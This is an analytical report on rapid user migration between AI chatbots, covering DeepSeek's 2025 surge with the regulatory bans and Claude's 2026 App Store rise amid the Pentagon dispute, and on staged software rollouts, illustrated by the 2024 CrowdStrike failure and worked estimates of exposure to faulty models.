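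Governments had more control over their own devices. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists bans across the United States, Europe and Asia, beginning with the US Navy's. The Australian Government published its ban on 4 February. An employer can enforce a ban like this by blocking the site and deleting the app, but it can't easily stop an employee from pasting a work document into DeepSeek on a private phone.

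### Why nobody could recall R1

Removing DeepSeek's app from a store or blocking its website does not affect the copies of R1 that other people run. DeepSeek had released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Microsoft offered R1 on its Azure cloud by 29 January, and Amazon offered it the next day. By the time of the Italian order, DeepSeek was one of several companies hosting R1.

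Running R1 on other companies' servers partly eased the privacy problem. Someone who used R1 through Azure sent their prompts to Microsoft instead of DeepSeek. India's finance ministry told its staff on 29 January to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, off office devices, while India's technology minister said Indian servers could host the open model after security checks. Microsoft banned its own employees from using DeepSeek's service while offering R1 to its customers. These positions are consistent if the concern is where the data goes.

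Hosting the model in the United States helps much less if the fault is in the model itself, because a copy in Virginia has the same weights as one in Hangzhou, although its host can add filters or instructions. According to Christakis and Raj, the US testing office CAISI reported in autumn 2025 that DeepSeek's models had security weaknesses and repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did.

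Suppose someone had discovered in February 2025 that R1 regularly gave dangerous medical advice. DeepSeek could have changed the model in its app within hours. Microsoft and Amazon could have withdrawn their versions once they heard about the fault and agreed it was serious. A clinic running R1 on its own server would have kept using it until someone there learned of the problem. Many developers also adapt open models for new purposes and publish them under other names, and the fault could have persisted in those versions.

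Some official measures did cover the weights, but only on machines that the authority or institution controlled. In August 2025, the University of Idaho followed US Department of Energy requirements and banned DeepSeek's models, including downloadable ones, from the department's devices. In February, Luxembourg's data protection authority had only advised organisations not to install the model files.

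CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Downloads measure developers' interest rather than the number of users, because one download can serve a million customers and an automated test system can download the same model every night without serving any.

### Who could see the use

DeepSeek can observe what people do with its own app and API. Microsoft can see some of the use on Azure, depending on its agreements with customers, and Apple and Google know how many people installed the app from their stores. Someone who runs R1 on a private server may keep no records. Nobody can see all of this activity, and no rule required these companies to combine their data.

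When South Korea announced the suspension, its commission had no estimate of how many people in the country used DeepSeek, according to PBS. The figure of 1.2 million came from a commercial analyst, and the commission could not have worked out the extent of exposure without a similar estimate.

The problem continued as DeepSeek added products. Its platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September 2026 to 1.54 million by early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). That figure includes only people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers.

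Splitting use among many hosts makes rare faults harder to recognise. If a hundred hosts share traffic equally, a fault that would appear ten times a day at a single provider appears about once every ten days at each host, and each may dismiss it as an odd answer.

Open weights make outside testing easier, which probably helps researchers find faults they already suspect. But testing doesn't show them what users are asking, so it can't replace monitoring by the hosts.

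### How much of the surge lasted

In March 2025 DeepSeek entered a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, which ranks websites by monthly visits and phone apps by monthly use, as a leading challenger to ChatGPT. By August, according to a16z, its mobile use had fallen 22% from its peak, and its web traffic had fallen more than 40% from its February peak but was still above half that level. These totals include some new users, so they don't show how many of the early users stayed.

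The decline appears to have been steeper in the United States. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) summarises an interview in which Moore, who compiles the a16z ranking, discussed DeepSeek's collapse there after its weeks in the headlines, but it gives no US user numbers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some developers using DeepSeek through OpenRouter left and later returned.

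In China, by contrast, DeepSeek's app had 130 million monthly users, behind Doubao and Qwen, according to the research firm QuestMobile's report on the first half of 2026 (凤凰网, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026). Another firm, Xsignal, put it at 139 million in July, down 15.9% from June, which implies about 165 million in June (杜 and 罗, *AI App月报*, 2026). Thirteen of the twenty largest AI apps also lost users in July, so the fall may have had little to do with DeepSeek itself. The two firms' totals are hard to compare, since QuestMobile put Doubao at 382 million users and Xsignal put it at 529 million.

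Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft's January 2026 estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, with low shares in North America and Europe. Some of that use was unrelated to the surge. DeepSeek appears to come installed on Chinese phones, including Huawei's, in several regions, and American services face restrictions in Russia and Belarus.

A simple explanation for DeepSeek's low share in the West is that people tried a new free app and went back to the one they already used. Christakis and Raj instead credit regulators, government bans and the resulting bad publicity. They may be partly right about Europe, but DeepSeek also declined in the United States, which never banned private use.

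### What regulators concluded

South Korea's commission reported on 24 April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent user data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent, and had lacked safeguards for children under 14. The commission also examined a line in the privacy policy about collecting users' typing rhythms. DeepSeek said it had never collected this data and removed the line. The company agreed to delete the transferred prompts, and had already added an opt-out for users who didn't want their text used for training. Its app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, 92 days after the surge.

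European authorities achieved less. Greece's regulator ordered DeepSeek on 21 May to appoint a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek did so a week later. Italy's order was still in force in January 2026. In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek in May to remove its app or stop transferring data to China in ways she considered unlawful. DeepSeek did neither, so she notified Apple and Google. They were free to reject her notice, and the app was still in their stores when Christakis and Raj wrote. Christakis and Raj also question her legal argument, because they read the EU's rules on transfers as not covering a foreign company that collects data directly from users.

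Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. South Korea's regulator had a record of tough penalties, including an order to destroy AI models, and DeepSeek may have valued that market more. They also allow that DeepSeek may have been overwhelmed. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, and regulators in a dozen countries were writing to it at once. A company this small can gain millions of users in a week, much faster than it can hire and train a compliance department.

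### Whether trial use was harmless

Much of the early use probably came from people who installed the app, asked it a few questions and stopped. Most of them could still use ChatGPT or another service. If that is right, the download figures exaggerate the risk, because a person who used DeepSeek for two days added only two user-days of exposure.

This is a good argument about faults that do harm through long reliance, such as a model that gradually encourages a user's false beliefs. It is also a reason to be careful with the 16 million downloads, which are weak evidence of how much people used the app.

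It works less well for privacy, because a single message can expose sensitive information. Someone testing a new chatbot might ask for a poem, or might paste in a contract to compare the chatbot's summary with ChatGPT's. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how often users shared documents like this. But the exposed logs contained real chats, and new users were arriving while the database was open or just after it was closed. Deleting the app afterwards would not have removed a prompt from DeepSeek's servers. The Korean order required DeepSeek to delete prompts it had passed to another company, but it came three months after the surge and applied only to users in South Korea.

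## Claude, February and March 2026: users change companies over a political dispute

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store on 28 February 2026. As with DeepSeek a year earlier, a smaller rival overtook ChatGPT within days. This time a dispute over military contracts triggered the move, so many of the people who switched were choosing between companies rather than models.

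### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the deal contained the safeguards Anthropic had asked for.

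Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott and posted guides to deleting an account and switching to Claude. A Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT drew 30,000 upvotes, and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. By Monday, Altman had conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

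While consumers were moving to Claude, the government was leaving it far more slowly. Agencies had six months to replace Claude in their systems, whereas a consumer could install an app and open an account in a few minutes.

### From 131st place to first

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Passes ChatGPT, Now #1, on Apple's 'Top Apps' Chart* (2026) quotes Sensor Tower figures that put Claude at 131st in the US on 30 January and mostly between 20th and 50th in February. AgentWiki's *Claude App Store Surge* gives Claude's rank on several days in the last week of February.

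| Date in 2026 | Claude's US rank | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 131st | – |
| Early February | 42nd | Anthropic is about to run its Super Bowl ads |
| 25 February | 6th | The Pentagon dispute is growing |
| 26 February | 4th | The dispute continues |
| 27 February, late | 2nd | The government blacklists Anthropic; OpenAI announces its deal |
| 28 February | 1st | Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread |

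Part of this climb had nothing to do with the Pentagon. On 8 February Anthropic ran a Super Bowl ad that mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, estimated that Claude's daily downloads rose from 62,000 to 225,000. In *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the app-data firm Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to better products and paid campaigns, and plays down the political motive.

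Apptopia's figures for March make the dispute look more important than that. Claude had 7.4 million downloads that month, nearly three times its February total. Advertising and new features may have continued to help, but the Super Bowl ad should have had its largest effect in February, when the game was played. Chart ranks can't be used to measure how much each cause contributed, because apps near the top are usually much further apart in downloads than apps around 100th place. Moving from fourth to first may have taken more new downloads than moving from 131st to 42nd.

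Apptopia found that ChatGPT still had more US downloads than Claude on 28 February and 1 March, even though Claude led Apple's chart. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude moved ahead across all US phones on 2 March, although Quiroz-Gutierrez found it fifth in Google's store that day, with ChatGPT second.

ChatGPT was back in first place on Apple's chart by 9 March. TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) took this as a sign that the news had driven the surge and that consumers' habits had not really changed. But Claude's daily use was far higher in March than in February.

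### How much of ChatGPT's audience moved

On 1 March Anthropic's Mike Krieger announced more than a million Claude sign-ups a day, according to AgentWiki. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, WKBW reported. If every new Claude account came from someone leaving ChatGPT, one day's sign-ups would equal 0.11% of ChatGPT's weekly users, a week's about 0.8%, and a month's 3.4%. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, since some newcomers had never used ChatGPT much and others kept both.

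Sensor Tower found that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose about 295% from one day to the next on 28 February, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That is nearly four times the previous day's number, but without that number nobody can work out how many people deleted the app. If 100,000 people normally deleted it each day, a figure invented for illustration, the extra 295,000 would be 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. People who delete the app also keep their accounts and can still use ChatGPT on the web.

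The number of people using each app is a better sign of migration. Apptopia estimated that Claude's share of daily users among seven US chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell from 42% to 38.7%. The market grew 5% that month. If that growth refers to daily users, ChatGPT lost about 3% of its own, and Claude gained several times as many as ChatGPT lost, so many of Claude's new daily users must have come from elsewhere or used both apps on the same day. ChatGPT's US daily use had been falling for months before the dispute, and its downloads rose 8% in March.

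This migration made the US market slightly less concentrated. The seven apps' shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,740 in February and 2,510 in March, on a scale where 10,000 means one supplier has the whole market. A fault confined to ChatGPT would have affected a somewhat smaller share of daily use in March than in February.

A number of users that is tiny for the market leader can be very large for the company they move to. Anthropic's US daily users grew by 167% in one month. Anthropic could not choose when this happened, whereas a provider can choose the date of a planned default switch.

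### The outage of 2 March

Claude failed on the Monday after it reached first place. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) gives this sequence, in UTC:

- **11:49:** Anthropic posts that it is investigating.
- **12:21:** It reports that the API is working and that the trouble lies in claude.ai and in logging in and out.
- **13:22:** It says it has identified the problem.
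- **13:37:** It finds that some API methods are failing too.
- **15:25:** It applies a fix.
- **15:47:** It closes the incident, just under four hours after the first notice.

The services affected were claude.ai, the developer console, the API, the programming tool Claude Code and Claude for Government. Anthropic told reporters that it was facing "unprecedented demand" and that businesses with Claude built into their own systems were unaffected, according to Carrier Management (2026). The claim about businesses was too broad if any of them relied on the API methods that failed. Developers may also have been unable to sign in to the console to find out what was wrong.

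The AI Track's *Claude AI Down Twice in 24 Hours as Demand Surge Strains Anthropic* reports that Anthropic announced at 16:37 that claude.ai and its apps were back. But thirteen minutes later the company was investigating errors in its Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). Another outage followed on 3 March, although Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by second outage in two days amid demand surge* (2026) cited only about 250 user reports that morning.

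User reports on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failing services, peaked at nearly 2,000 around 11:40 UTC, nine minutes before Anthropic's first public notice, though Anthropic's staff may already have known about the outage. Two hours later the consumer apps were still down, but complaints had fallen by two-thirds, presumably because people had stopped reporting a problem that everyone knew about.

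Demand is a plausible cause of the Monday outage, but Anthropic's incident log contains no technical explanation, and the timing alone is weak evidence. On 11 March Claude had another outage of almost three hours, and Anthropic traced it to a database that slowed down after routine maintenance, according to zurfer in *Claude.ai Service Outage*.

An outage stops people from using a model, so it adds no exposure to faults in the model. The risk is indirect, because the engineers who restore the service may be the same people the company would need to investigate strange answers. Incident reports rarely mention work that staff put off.

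### Strain beyond the servers

Public evidence shows that users arrived and services failed. Outsiders have to infer the effects on Anthropic's support and safety teams from how such work is normally done.

| Possible strain | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins and unavailable apps | Anthropic's incident log | Documented; demand as the cause is Anthropic's suggestion |
| A much larger free service | Free active users up more than 60% since the start of the year; daily sign-ups quadrupled | Documented by company figures |
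| Different kinds of users | People joined for political reasons and after a mass-market ad | Inferred |
| More abuse reports | More accounts and conversations | Inferred |
| Longer support queues | Login failures and many first-time users | Inferred |
| Monitoring tuned to earlier users | The mix of conversations probably changed | Inferred |

The number of paid subscribers also grew. Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude takes top App Store spot after Trump’s federal ban*, reports that it more than doubled in 2026, while Business Today dates the doubling from October. Paying customers may expect quicker help than free users, especially during an outage.

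Abuse review can fall behind even if the newcomers behave like the old users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, and reviewers can check 10,000 flags a day. At 10 million conversations a day, they keep up. If use rises by 60%, they receive 16,000 flags a day, and after a week 42,000 are waiting. They can raise the threshold so that the classifier flags fewer conversations, but they will also miss more real abuse.

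A change in who uses the model is harder to deal with. Claude was popular with programmers before the surge and remained so afterward. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June and found that Claude was the main tool for 33% of coding tasks, although only 7% of users made it their main assistant overall. The survey does not separate people who joined in March, so it can't show how they differed from other users.

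Suppose 1% of established users' conversations are about health, compared with 5% of newcomers' conversations. If newcomers come to account for 40% of all conversations, the overall share rises to 2.6%. Reports of bad medical answers would more than double without any change in the model. An analyst comparing March with January might suspect a new fault, or might dismiss a real fault as an effect of the new users. Separate baselines for new and established accounts would help, but the new accounts have no earlier months to compare with.

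The newcomers might also have made Claude safer in the long run. People who ask about medicines or family disputes can expose weaknesses that a programmer would not encounter. Anthropic would benefit only if it had enough staff to read reports of them.

### Moving a chatbot's memory

Many chatbots keep a memory of facts and preferences that they draw on in later conversations. On 27 February Anthropic introduced a feature that made it easier to import history from other chatbots. On 2 March, the day of the outage, it extended Claude's memory from paying users to free ones, according to KQ2. Anthropic thus made joining more attractive during its surge, whereas DeepSeek had limited registrations during its own.

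A switching cost is whatever a person gives up or has to redo when changing services. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history, and the personalisation that providers build on it, first among switching costs. With an import tool, someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a job, a diet and a half-written novel can start using Claude from an existing record instead of explaining it all again.

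In *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten people recorded their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. Four of them sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to another seemed more trouble than any improvement was worth. One of the four, a wildlife photographer, said Gemini already knew he loved birds and that he could spend a whole day "taming Claude" to understand this.

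Pyo and colleagues studied ten people, all between 23 and 29, so their study can show that this burden exists but not how common it is. They recruited only people who regularly used at least two services, which excluded anyone who found switching too much trouble to try a second one.

Importing memories removes only part of the work of switching. A developer still has to reconnect tools, permissions and automated tests. That work can be worthwhile, as when the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek for a large saving. Claude was already fourth in the App Store the day before Anthropic introduced its import tool, so the timing does not prove that the tool caused much of the surge.

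Easier switching helps people leave a faulty model, including Claude if a rival offers a similar tool, but it could also make monitoring harder. If one chatbot has stored false information about a user's health, an import could carry it to the next. Anthropic would then see odd answers on a new account without seeing the conversations that led to them. This concern is based on how the import feature works, not on a documented case from March.

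### ChatGPT passes a billion users and falls below half

In June 2026, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's market share had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at about 10.3%, according to Nolan (2026). It also reported that month that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly app users faster than any previous app.

Both can be true because the share compares services' monthly users (Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026)). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports more than 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by that service's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion each time. That total appears to add up every service's users, so that a person who uses three assistants is counted three times. ChatGPT's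 share can therefore fall when one of its users tries Claude, even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before.

ChatGPT probably added more users than Claude did over the year. TechSpot reports growth of 62% for ChatGPT and 640% for Claude. ChatGPT ended the year with a billion users, so it gained about 380 million. If Claude's figure of 245 million is comparable, it gained about 210 million.

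Other measures give quite different pictures of the same market:

| Estimate | Period in 2026 | What it counts | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | March | Daily users of seven US apps | 38.7% | 10% |
| Sensor Tower | End of May | Monthly users | 46.4% | 10.3% |
| Zou | June | US users' main assistant | 58% | 7% |
| Graphite | September | Web and app sessions on six services | Over 81% | Under 10% |

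The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). A session is a visit, so a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week adds far more to ChatGPT's share than to Gemini's. Graphite also left out Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI. Graphite's estimate is probably closer to how much people rely on each service, and Sensor Tower's is closer to how many people could encounter a fault at least once in a month.

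Even the ratio of Claude's users to ChatGPT's is uncertain. Sensor Tower's May figures imply that Claude had 22% as many users as ChatGPT. A November ranking of phone apps put the ratio at 8%, though with 21.8% of the revenue, according to Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026). Claude may have lost users in between, but a difference this large more likely comes from what each firm counted.

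Claude's place in these rankings in May and June shows that the spring growth left a lasting audience. Determining whether the boycotters stayed would require retention figures for the people who joined around 28 February.

### How many people use more than one assistant

Estimates of multi-homing, or using more than one AI platform, range from a fifth of users to more than four-fifths. At the high end, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) analysed 237 responses from late 2025. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, 17.6% (about 30) had used only one platform in the previous six months, and more than half had used at least three.

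The survey by Awan and colleagues is weak evidence about the people who joined Claude in March. It ended before the Pentagon dispute and includes only 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI daily. The six-month window also counts someone who dropped one service in August and started another in September.

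Zou, of the company Profound, used a larger online panel, weighted to resemble US users of AI. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% chose different main assistants for different tasks. The shares who had used each of eight services in the past month add up to an average of about 2.9 services per person. Apptopia, by contrast, found that one in five AI users had multiple apps (Fortune (2026)). Phone data would miss someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Copilot on an office computer, which may explain part of the gap.

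Claude seems to be a second assistant for most of its users. In Zou's survey, 34% of respondents had used it in the past month and 7% relied on it most. If Claude developed a serious fault, most of its users could return to a service they already knew.

Some people who use several assistants could also catch a wrong answer by comparing models. Four of the ten people in Pyo and colleagues' study checked one model's output with another when they needed it to be reliable. One asked Gemini for evidence supporting ChatGPT's answer, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. People who use a single assistant, the majority by Apptopia's count, rarely get to make that comparison.

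## The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and how software makers stage releases

The people who moved to DeepSeek and Claude chose when to go, but in a default switch the provider chooses for them, as software makers do when they ship an update. Software makers usually stage the rollout, releasing the new version to a growing share of users with checks between steps. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent one small file to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed.

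### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, protects companies' computers from attackers. A program called the sensor runs on each machine and looks for suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike releases new versions, which contain code, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of settings that describe new kinds of attack, but it did not release these in stages.

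Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified under oath in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these files a day, each to all customers "in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). He said CrowdStrike had never treated the files as code because they held only settings. Speed mattered because a customer without the latest file may fail to detect the latest attack.

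But new settings can make old code do something it has never done. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that nobody noticed because the 21st field held a wildcard in the tests and in the first files that used the feature. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July a new file required a specific match in that field, and the sensor read past the end of its list of values and crashed.

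If an ordinary program does this, only that program stops. Here the whole computer crashed, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Code there "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

CrowdStrike had staged the release of version 7.11, which contained the mismatch, but the stages did not expose it because no file yet used the 21st field. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of the file that later used that field.

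### 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good one at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that were online in that period and ran version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's software could receive it. It was just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers were probably switched off, and the same release on a weekday morning might have done more damage there.

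Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest US companies, and an insurance firm, Parametrix, estimated losses of $5.4 billion. A count of machines is a poor measure of how much depends on them, and a model's share of users or tokens has the same limitation.

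Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many restarted, loaded the faulty file and crashed again before they could download the corrected one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, because a cable connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. For a virtual server, an administrator could detach the disk, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and put the disk back.

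Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to work around the clock on the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, three days after the crash. Meanwhile, criminals circulated fake recovery manuals and repair tools that contained malicious software, so customers also had to work out which instructions to trust.

The number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. These figures cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows machines, including those that never crashed, so they overstate the recovery rate among those that did. If, hypothetically, half the machines had crashed, the roughly 3% still offline on 24 July would have been about 6% of the crashed ones.

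Most of the damage came after CrowdStrike had found the fault and replaced the file. If every machine had recovered at that point, the outage would have caused at most about 460,000 machine-days of downtime (8.5 million machines for 78 minutes). If repairs took one day on average, the total would be more than 8.5 million machine-days.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also started treating settings files as code. Each new file now goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, with a wait after each step to collect data. Customers can choose to receive these files early, receive them later, or refuse them altogether. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice,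 and that customers who wait go without the newest information about threats.

By July 2025 the sensor could also put a computer into safe mode automatically after repeated crashes, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*. Unlike staging alone, this addresses the slow repairs.

Of these changes, staging would have been the most likely to prevent the disaster without anyone knowing about the 21st field. The fault crashed a machine the next time Windows reported activity of the kind the file covered, so releasing the file to a few hundred computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec had already begun releasing updates incrementally and built an automatic rollback after a faulty update crashed its customers' computers in 2007.

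### Staging a release, step by step

A staged release begins with a small group. Armitage (2018), in *Staged releases allow you to bring new features to your users quickly*, describes a typical week for an Android app with 100,000 users. On Monday the developer gives the new version to its testers, and on Tuesday to all its employees. On Wednesday it offers the version to a random 10% of users. On Thursday it reads the crash reports and feedback and, if they look good, offers the version to everyone. On Friday it makes no changes, so that nobody has to spend the weekend fixing problems. An app with a million users might offer the version to only 1% of them at first.

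Engineers call the first group of real users the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary over the same period with a control group that still has the old version. Comparing results from before and after the release is riskier, because people use a service differently at weekends and many other things change over time.

The two groups need separate figures. In Google's example, a new version handles 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. That is only 1% of all requests, which can look like ordinary noise. Google advises using at most perhaps a dozen measures, starting with clear signs of trouble such as crashes and failed requests. If the new version does much worse than the control, software can pause the release or call an engineer.

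Next, the developer widens the release. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* sets a fixed schedule for automatic updates, which reach 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on successive days. Suppose an app has 100 million daily users who install each update as soon as it is offered. A faulty version would have had 8 million user-days of use by the end of day 3 and 88 million by the end of day 6. Half of the users would have it by then, so the schedule protects users mainly when the developer notices a fault in the first few days.

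Smith (2019), who makes the step-counting app Pedometer++, used Apple's schedule for a change that was hard to test and found a few things to fix before everyone had the update. He released his next update to all users immediately, and it reached around 80% of them in a couple of days.

A developer who finds a fault can halt the release. Apple allows pauses of up to 30 days in total, but without a pause the release continues on schedule to 100%. On Google Play, the percentage stays the same until the developer raises it, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. Google's system is safer when nobody is monitoring the release. Both systems have gaps, though. Anyone can manually download the new version from Apple's store during a phased release, and Google Play can stage only updates, so an app that millions of people install for the first time gets no such protection.

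Rolling back a release is harder on phones than on servers. When a developer halts a release on Google Play, people who already have the faulty version keep it. To replace it, the developer has to release a fixed version or reissue the old one under a higher version number so that phones accept it as an update. On a server, the operator can send requests back to the old version if it is still running.

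Some faults get through anyway. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those users would notice.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the first group uses a new version for 10,000 sessions and nothing goes wrong. If each session fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

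(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million sessions a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to 100 failures a day would take 3 million clean sessions.

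Even this is optimistic. Ten thousand sessions by 200 employees are less informative than sessions by 10,000 randomly chosen customers. The rule also holds only if someone recognises every failure. If people recognise only one in ten, the same clean test is consistent with 300,000 failures a day.

CrowdStrike said it trusted the July file partly because four earlier files for the new feature had worked. So few trials require the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of about 53% on the failure rate. All four files also had the wildcard in the 21st field, so they did not test that field.

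### What slower migration saves

Exposure to a faulty version can be measured in user-days, by adding up its daily users from release to fix. The total depends on how fast people migrate to that version, as the following example with invented figures shows.

A provider moves 100 million daily users to a new model at an even pace over either 1 day or 30 days. The model has a fault that produces one recognised report per million user-days. The provider acts after 100 reports, and the fix takes 2 days.

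In the one-day migration, the number of users rises from zero to 100 million over the first day, averaging 50 million, which produces 50 million user-days and 50 reports. The other 50 reports take another half day, so detection comes at day 1.5. The 2 days of response add 200 million user-days, for a total of 300 million.

In the 30-day migration, exposure after *t* days is 100 million × *t*²/60 user-days. It reaches 100 million user-days when *t*² = 60, at about day 7.7, when 26 million people have moved. If the migration continues during the 2-day response, exposure grows by about 58 million user-days, to a total of about 158 million.

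In both cases, people use the faulty model for 100 million user-days before the fault is detected, because it takes that much use to produce 100 reports. When people are moved slowly, those reports take longer to accumulate. Moving slowly saves 142 million user-days, all of them during the response, when fewer people are using the faulty model.

A faster response can reduce exposure as much as a slower migration can. If the provider could roll back in 2 hours instead of 2 days, total exposure would be about 108 million user-days for the one-day migration and 102 million for the 30-day one. Halting the 30-day migration at detection, but still taking 2 days to complete the fix, would reduce exposure by only about 7 million user-days.

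Slow migration is more valuable when the provider detects problems earlier, because poor monitoring wastes much of the extra time. Suppose the provider sorts reports by model version, as Google recommends for other measures, and can therefore act after 10 reports instead of 100. Exposure then falls to 195 million user-days for the one-day migration and 33 million for the 30-day one.

Some faults, such as the privacy failures at DeepSeek, can do harm in a single use. For these, the number of people who have used the model matters more than user-days. By the time of the fix, 100 million people have used it in the one-day migration and about 32 million in the other.

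### When a staged rollout finds nothing

The results change a good deal if the fault is rare, slow to appear or something attackers can exploit.

| Case | Detection, 1-day migration | Detection, 30-day migration | Exposure, 1-day migration | Exposure, 30-day migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Day 1.5 | Day 7.7 | 300 million | 158 million |
| Provider acts after 10 reports | Day 0.4 | Day 2.4 | 195 million | 33 million |
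| Reports are 100 times rarer | Day 100.5 | Day 115 | 10.2 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Reports begin after 21 days of use | Day 22.5 | Day 28.7 | 2.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Attackers wait until everyone has moved | Day 2 | Day 31 | 300 million under attack | 300 million under attack |

A rare fault goes undetected during both rollouts. Even the slower one produces only 1.5 billion user-days before it is complete, so a fault that needs 10 billion to generate 100 reports will show up long afterwards. Slowing the migration does not reduce exposure to such a fault unless the provider extends it over many months.

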